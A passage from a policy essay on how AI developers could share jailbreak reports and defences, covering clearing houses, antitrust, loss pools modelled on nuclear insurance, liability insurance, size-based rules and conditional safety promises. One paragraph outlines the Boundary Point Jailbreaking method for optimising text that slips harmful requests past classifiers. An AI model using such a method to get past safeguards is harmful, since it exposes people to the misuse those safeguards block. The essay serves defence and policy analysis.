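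The tool that Zhu and colleagues helped to build, also called FLARE-AI, lets a researcher fill in one form, with only six required fields, and choose who should receive it. It suggests developers, security bodies and public databases to send the report to, based on what the report describes. When the tool launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

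One of the connected organisations is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The university says its experts will review FLARE-AI reports and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on their models. This extends a proven system to AI, but CERT/CC cannot make a developer fix anything.

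Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to accept reports all year, check who is submitting them and grade every jailbreak by the same standard. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the developers fixed it. Afterwards the researcher could publish the work and receive a payment that the developers jointly funded. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

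Those figures would help reveal free riding, which the Forum's members can currently keep private. The joint payments would also be open to free riding, because every developer would like the others to fund them. The developers would need to agree on each company's share in advance.

CNAS proposes giving much of this work to the US government. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, would collect new jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on models from across the industry. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

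Defences can become outdated quickly. In January 2026, testing had just found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's newer classifiers. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker starts with harmful requests that the model refuses, then randomly distorts their text until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score to improve an added piece of text, while gradually removing the distortion. Eventually the added text gets undistorted harmful requests past the safeguards. A developer that had copied the best defences in January could have needed new ones by spring, so sharing knowledge once is worth much less than continuing to share it.

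A government clearing house could test more models than any company can, and it could compel a response. But CNAS also wants the government to use the results to decide when to restrict a model, and developers may be slow to report their own flaws to an agency that could take their product off the market. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. Developers would probably tell an independent body more, though it would have less power to act on the reports.

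### Can rivals lawfully cooperate on safety?

US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever reasons the companies give. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety agreements would often come under the rule of reason, but a company can't be sure in advance that it would win.

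Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage cooperation that courts would allow. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help developers decide whether and how to work together on safety standards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased models, though they could also have wanted to protect trade secrets.

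Antitrust law is a weak excuse for refusing to share jailbreaks, though it is a better reason to be careful about joint pauses in development. A jailbreak report doesn't limit anyone's sales and needn't contain prices. The Forum also says its procedures ensure antitrust compliance, and its members have exchanged jailbreaks under them. Felstead's hardest case is an agreement to stop developing certain models until they are safe, since this limits what the companies produce.

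Existing laws offer some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences. Felstead thinks some AI safety research may already fall under this exemption, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

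Federal agencies could also act without Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines describing which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Felstead proposes bringing them back with a section on AI safety. Meanwhile, developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, though this takes more effort than relying on guidelines.

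A payoff cap would raise harder antitrust questions than the present exchange does, because whoever applied it would have to know each developer's expected losses, spending on defence and income from the products it restricts. FDD notes that when the two agencies issued a statement in 2014 reassuring companies about sharing cybersecurity information, they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Developers would be safer giving such figures to a regulator or an independent body than to one another.

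### What small developers get

None of the Forum's six members is small. In February 2026, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of leading models, and it was still working on this in May. Even if the trial goes ahead, a company like SpaceXAI would probably join before a start-up with 30 employees.

Reciprocity makes it harder for small developers to join. With few researchers, a small developer will seldom discover a jailbreak that Anthropic or Google doesn't already know, so it has little to offer in return. But sending it a report that has already been written might cost only $5,000. In the earlier example, a member spent $50,000 writing up a jailbreak and gained $20,000 from preventing an incident at another company. If an incident at the small developer would hurt the sender as much, the sender would gain from sharing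 the existing report even if it got nothing back.

The main drawback of a larger membership is that a leak becomes more likely. A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, and a start-up may not protect it as well as Microsoft can. The Forum could reduce this risk by giving outsiders finished tools instead of the jailbreaks. It has said it wants to distribute tools and resources more widely, including some that are too sensitive to publish.

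Many small companies don't need to join a group for sharing defences, because they run their chatbots on OpenAI's or Anthropic's service and benefit when the provider repairs its safeguards. Companies that train and run their own models are at the greatest disadvantage, because they have to find out about a flaw and then fix it themselves.

An independent clearing house would suit these companies better than a membership club, because it would tell every affected developer about a jailbreak, even those with nothing to trade. But someone would first have to discover that a little-known model was affected, and a researcher is unlikely to test a jailbreak on dozens of obscure models. CNAS's proposal has an advantage here because government agencies would do the testing.

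A small developer that learns of a jailbreak from a report still has to pay for a new filter and test it. With a ready-made set of training examples, it could skip some of that work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearing house to host such data securely and help developers share their fixes. This would help small developers more than jailbreak reports alone, because it would reduce the fixed costs that burden small companies most.

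Even this would not help a developer that doesn't want to spend anything on defence. Regulators also shouldn't assume that only small developers are falling behind, given Google's results in the FAR.AI tests.

The biggest companies may soon write standards for the industry as well. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three developers want a body modelled on FINRA, through which US stockbroking firms regulate themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could spread good defences quickly, but its founders could choose tests that small rivals would struggle to afford.

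Something similar has already happened with the US government's rules for reviewing new models. In September 2026, Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the unpublished rules but most open-source developers had not. A developer can't prepare for a standard it can't see, and may lose customers to a rival that has been working towards it for months.

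## Rules that could limit unequal outcomes between developers

No rule caps the gap between AI developers' payoffs, but four arrangements could narrow it. Developers could pool their losses, or large developers could pay for defences that small ones use for free. Governments could set minimum standards that depend on a developer's size, and developers could make safety promises that lapse if rivals don't match them. Some of these would work by raising protection, but others would mainly move money between developers, which can weaken their reasons to protect themselves.

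### Pooling losses

In a loss pool, members jointly pay part of any member's loss. Suppose a pool in the two-group game, where 80% of players would lose 1 and 20% would lose 3, pays half of every loss and everyone contributes equally. Each player then bears only half of its own loss, and in a very large population its effort doesn't noticeably change its contribution to the pool, so everyone makes half as much effort as without the pool.

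| | Low-loss effort | High-loss effort | Low-loss cost | High-loss cost | Average cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.829 | 2.217 | 1.107 | 1.388 |
| Pool pays half, equal contributions | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.055 | 1.902 | 1.224 | 0.847 |
| Pool pays half, discounts for effort | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.932 | 1.806 | 1.107 | 0.874 |
| Pool pays a quarter, effort required | 0.72 | 1.32 | 0.817 | 1.822 | 1.018 | 1.005 |

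The simple pool in the second row narrows the gap by more than a third, but it does this by moving money from low-loss to high-loss players while protection falls. Low-loss players' cost rises by 0.226. A little under half of that increase goes to the high-loss group, and the rest comes from weaker protection. A regulator who looked only at the gap would miss this loss of protection and wrongly conclude that the pool had worked.

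Inspection can restore the lost incentive. In the third row, inspectors measure each player's effort, and the pool gives a discount equal to the payout this effort saves. Players return to their original efforts, so the pool moves money without reducing protection. In the fourth row, the pool pays only a quarter of each loss and covers only players who make the efforts that minimise average cost. Both groups are then better off than with no pool.

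However, membership would have to be compulsory. If a low-loss player left the pool in the fourth row and went back to an effort of 0.30, its cost would fall from 0.817 to 0.703, because it would still benefit from everyone else's protection.

The pool could instead charge each player its own expected payout. That would also restore effort, but high-loss players would pay for their own larger losses, so the original gap of 1.388 would return and the pool would even out only the differences due to luck.

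Pooling weakens the incentive less when there are few members, because each member pays a noticeable share of every claim. With five developers, one of whom has high losses, the simple pool cuts the low-loss developers' effort by 30% and the high-loss developer's by 38%. Sharing losses also gives low-loss developers a stake in the high-loss developer's safety, much as group payment did in the vaccination experiment with students. But low-loss developers would make more effort than without a pool only if the high-loss developer had more than 21 times as much to lose as they did.

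A pool also has to check claims, because a developer that could recover half of its claimed losses would have a reason to exaggerate them. Lost sales are hard to prove, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

### What nuclear operators added to their pool

US nuclear power has both an equally funded pool and a system of inspection. The pool covers harm to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of 95 reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the insurance and shared payments could provide about $16.3 billion. To protect owners' finances, the law limits the main payments to $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

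When damage exceeds $500 million, the reactor that had the accident pays the same share of the excess as every other reactor, about 1%. The second layer alone therefore gives its owner little reason to prevent damage above that amount. But no accident has reached that layer. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors.

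After that accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and inspect one another's plants. According to an INPO report published by the NRC, every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor is a member. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, review each plant about every two years. INPO expected operators to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

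INPO's findings affect what members pay for insurance. Like the discounts in the third row of the table, this gives members a reason to take precautions. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site, and only NEIL currently sells it, so an operator that NEIL refused to cover couldn't buy the required insurance elsewhere.

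INPO reports that US plants are performing at record levels, but it is describing its own success. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer inspection or insurance, because the NRC inspected the same plants throughout and owners also have a strong reason to prevent accidents that could destroy their reactors.

Reactor operators share more with one another than AI developers do. INPO tells members not to use its information to gain a competitive advantage, and it keeps each plant's results confidential so that staff will speak frankly. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. AI developers also change their models far more often than operators rebuild reactors, so a review every two years would be too infrequent.

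New companies could find a pool like this hard to join. NEIL can demand an extra payment of ten times a member's annual premium. It also requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. An AI start-up would struggle to meet that requirement. INPO, however, advises new operators, starting during construction.

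The Price-Anderson Act exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the shared layer and requires them to carry at most $74 million of insurance. The government pays for further damage, up to a total of $560 million. This makes entry easier by moving risk to taxpayers and, above the limit, to victims. Critics call the Act's limits a subsidy even for large reactors. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while a similar US accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims have a guaranteed source of money and might wait longer for compensation in the ordinary courts.

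### Insurance for AI developers

Many insurers don't want to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes their withdrawal as a threat to the technology's spread. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says that start-ups and specialist insurers are filling some of the gaps. Demand for insurance may grow if developers face more lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration now favours using legal liability to enforce AI safety.

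The most detailed proposal is in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Insurance weakens a company's incentive to take care, but an insurer that must pay for accidents can counter this by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that these measures are more likely to outweigh the weakened incentive when the possible losses are very large. Studies of pollution insurance support this. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

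Trout recommends that the government require only the few most advanced developers to insure themselves, and only against specified catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. A requirement that covered many companies and everyday harms, with a limit of about $100 million, would achieve much less, because insurers would compete for customers, exclude the worst risks and make little effort to prevent accidents.

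No ordinary insurer is likely to offer $2 billion of cover, so Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that they own together. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout would also stop developers from insuring through a subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Otherwise the largest developers would insure themselves, and the mutual would lose the members with the most money and expertise.

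The insurance would be expensive. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost about 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. By comparison, $500 million of liability cover for a nuclear site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million, or 0.2%. Trout suggests that if the requirement also applied to smaller developers, the amount of cover could depend on how active they are.

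It would also be hard to set premiums that reward good defences. Insurers have almost no data on losses from AI, and Trout concedes that they may have to base prices on rough indicators such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Such prices would discourage risky business but wouldn't reward a company for a better classifier. Insurers could still refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication. Jailbreaks are a further difficulty, because insurers have struggled with crimes in which one target's security affects the danger to another.

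Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) later proposed that a mutual enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout is one of the paper's three writers, so it is not independent support for the idea.

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not afford the full cost, the others should pay the rest, instead of each being required to buy insurance. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Suppose a developer could pay $50 billion towards a $200 billion disaster, and one of its rivals would owe a fifth of the remaining $150 billion. If that rival shared a defence that lowered the chance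 of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would save $30 million in expected payments, so it would have a good reason to share.

Friedman's plan would not change the incentives of the developer that caused the disaster, which would still lose at most $50 billion. Its effect depends on rivals being able to inspect one another's companies and demand improvements. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but the plan would narrow the gap between developers only by making the careful ones pay for the careless one.

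*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal support for rare extreme losses. The industry pool is the weakest layer. Insurance against frequent small losses has sometimes made companies more careless, so the pool would need strict inspection. Developers may also take less care if they expect the government to pay for extreme losses.

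All these schemes need estimates of losses that have not yet happened. A US terrorism insurance programme could be a model. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. Developers or their insurers could do the same for a serious jailbreak. Because everyone would answer the same question, a company that understated or exaggerated its losses would be easier to spot. Insurers also have a financial reason to want accurate safety ratings, since they pay the claims. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that car insurers fund an independent institute that rates cars for safety.

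### Paying for other developers' defences

Free defensive tools raise protection without requiring anyone to report a payoff. Suppose the high-loss players in the two-group game are large developers who jointly give the low-loss players tools that halve the burden of any given effort. The low-loss players then double their effort to 0.60. Their cost falls from 0.829 to 0.712, and the high-loss players' cost falls from 2.217 to 2.001, not counting the price of the tools. Both groups gain as long as the tools cost each high-loss player less than about 0.22.

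However, if the tools cost each member of the worse-off group more than about 0.10, the payoff gap widens, because that group is paying for the improvement. A cap set at the original gap would then forbid a change that benefits everyone.

Whether a real developer would gain from supplying such tools depends on how attackers respond. Suppose that 100 attackers a year get past the safeguards of several small developers, and each has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that leads to new restrictions and costs a large developer $20 million. For $3 million a year, the large developer could supply a free tool that blocks 60% of these attackers. Some of the blocked attackers might turn to the large developer's model, where one in ten would succeed. Each success would have a 1% chance of causing a scandal that costs the large developer $200 million.

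| What attackers do | Saved at small developers | Lost on own model | Net gain after paying for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 blocked attackers give up | $12 million | 0 | $9 million |
| 20 of the 60 move to the large developer | $12 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| All 60 move to the large developer | $12 million | $12 million | −$3 million |
| The large developer's defences had already driven 50 more attackers to the small ones, and all those the tool blocks give up | $18 million | 0 | $15 million |

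Displacement can make the tool more or less valuable. A developer whose own defences push attackers towards weaker rivals has more to gain from strengthening those rivals, provided that scandals elsewhere also hurt it, but less to gain if the attackers then come back. Because no developer can see where blocked attackers go, a company deciding whether to fund a tool would have to guess which case applies.

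The Frontier Model Forum plans to develop and distribute more safety tools, so developers already have an organisation through which they could share the cost. With joint funding, each large company would be less tempted to wait for another to pay. The tools would also make entry cheaper for new developers. An outsider could test a tool directly, which is far simpler than measuring a company's payoff.

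The main objection is that small developers may spend less on their own defences, as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model did when their provider trained its chatbot more. If every small developer relied on one classifier, a single jailbreak could also work against all of them. They would depend on the large companies to keep repairing the classifier, and nothing would oblige those companies to continue once the repairs stopped being profitable. A public subsidy would be more dependable, but taxpayers would then pay for something the developers might have been willing to fund.

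### Standards that depend on size

California, New York and the European Union already place heavier duties on some developers than on others. To decide which developers face them, all three use the amount of computation used to train a model, and the two states also consider revenue.

| | Computation used in training | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
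| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | More than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's usual test for "systemic risk" | No revenue threshold, but simpler compliance for small and mid-sized companies |

The EU therefore covers models trained with a tenth of the computation, even if the developer earns very little. Its code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the binding duties in the AI Act. Both state laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. None of the three sets a minimum strength for jailbreak defences, so they are closer to rules about planning and openness than to a minimum level of protection.

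A minimum that forces large developers to raise their effort could widen the gap in payoffs. In the earlier game with one developer that has 40% of use and six that have 10% each, suppose a rule raises the large developer's effort from 0.42 to 0.80. Each small developer's cost falls from 0.846 to 0.800, while the large one's rises from 0.852 to 0.925. Their combined cost falls by 0.20, so the rule benefits the group but leaves the large developer worse off. The rule would work entirely by raising protection, without transferring money between developers.

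Regulators can measure revenue and computation much more easily than potential losses or the quality of a defence. A company might still understate the computation it used or divide its business into several firms, though SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, regardless of its revenue. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold but about 0.0015% for one earning $65 billion a year. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine grows with the company because fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue.

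A revenue threshold protects new companies, and it would still have covered Google and SpaceXAI, whose models were the weakest in FAR.AI's tests. But a sudden threshold can discourage growth if the duties are expensive. If a rule required a defence costing $20 million, a developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would lose money by growing. Duties that increased gradually with revenue would avoid this. A threshold could also make an exempt developer's model the easiest one to misuse.

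### When a weak standard lowers safety

A safety standard that applies to only some of the companies working on a product can make the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as a hospital chatbot. The first company invests in safety, then the second can add more, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, the companies choose only how much safety to add, and each company's cost is a constant times the square of that amount.

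Suppose the constant is 1 for both companies, and each unit of safety in the finished product earns 4, which they split equally. Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The product has a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires the second company to reach a safety level of 1.8, slightly below the 2 that the companies would have reached voluntarily. The first company can stop investing, because the second must meet the standard anyway. The product's safety falls to 1.8. The first company's profit rises to 3.6 and the second's falls to 0.36, so the first now gets nearly all the profit.

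Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the first company must reach 2 units and the second must bring the finished product to 4, each adds 2 units and earns 4. Both earn more than they would without a rule, because each can invest without worrying that the other will do less.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of cases, including ones where the companies also invest in performance. This happens when the rule applies only to the adapting company, or to both companies at too low a level, but not when it applies only to the company that builds the general-purpose model. Size thresholds mostly place duties on that company, so this danger is smaller under the California and New York laws than it would be under rules for chatbot operators alone.

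The result depends on one company building on another's work, so it doesn't show that a weak rule for a large developer would make its smaller rivals less safe. In the two-group game, one player's effort doesn't affect how much the others choose to do. But the result does suggest a risk in narrowing gaps by strengthening only the weaker party's duties. If a small company runs its chatbot on a large developer's model, the large developer may respond to stricter duties for the small company by leaving more of the safety work to that company.

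### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can make its safeguards conditional on competitors having similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said more broadly that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

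Such promises could help the two developers from the first example. Both would save money if both bought the defence, but neither had a selfish reason to buy it. If each will drop its defence when the other does, both can gain by keeping theirs.

This works only if each developer notices quickly when the other drops its defence. If the low-loss developer does so secretly, its yearly cost falls from $26 million to $18 million until its rival finds out and responds, then rises to $30 million. If the arrangement would otherwise last three years, cheating saves it money when it goes unnoticed for more than one year. The high-loss developer would have to go unnoticed for more than about two years and eight months, so the low-loss developer needs closer monitoring. A known end date would tempt both to stop early, since neither would have future cooperation to lose.

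Public tests such as FAR.AI's could show when a rival has weakened its defences, without anyone needing to know its profits or losses. They are less useful for account monitoring, which outsiders can't easily see. A developer that judges its rivals' safeguards itself could use a doubtful claim about them as an excuse to save money. An independent body could instead decide whether a rival had fallen short, as INPO's inspectors judge whether a nuclear plant meets the industry's standards.

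The strongest argument for these promises is that they remove a cautious company's fear of being the only one to pay, without requiring a regulator or payments between companies. They could also make outcomes more equal by raising protection, as they would for these two developers.

The same promises could undo protection across the industry. If five developers each promise to match the others, one careless newcomer could release all five from their commitments, even though defences on their models would still prevent some harm. The clause therefore has to specify which companies count as rivals, and a start-up with few users probably shouldn't count. A rival's open-weight model is a harder case because its release can't be reversed, so developers might never restore the safeguards they dropped in response.

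A developer could instead withdraw only the measures that a rival's release had made pointless. If specific dangerous information was already available from an open model, refusing to provide it would achieve less, but the developer would still have reason to monitor accounts for other attacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework was closer to this approach, since the company said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's even after relaxing its requirements.
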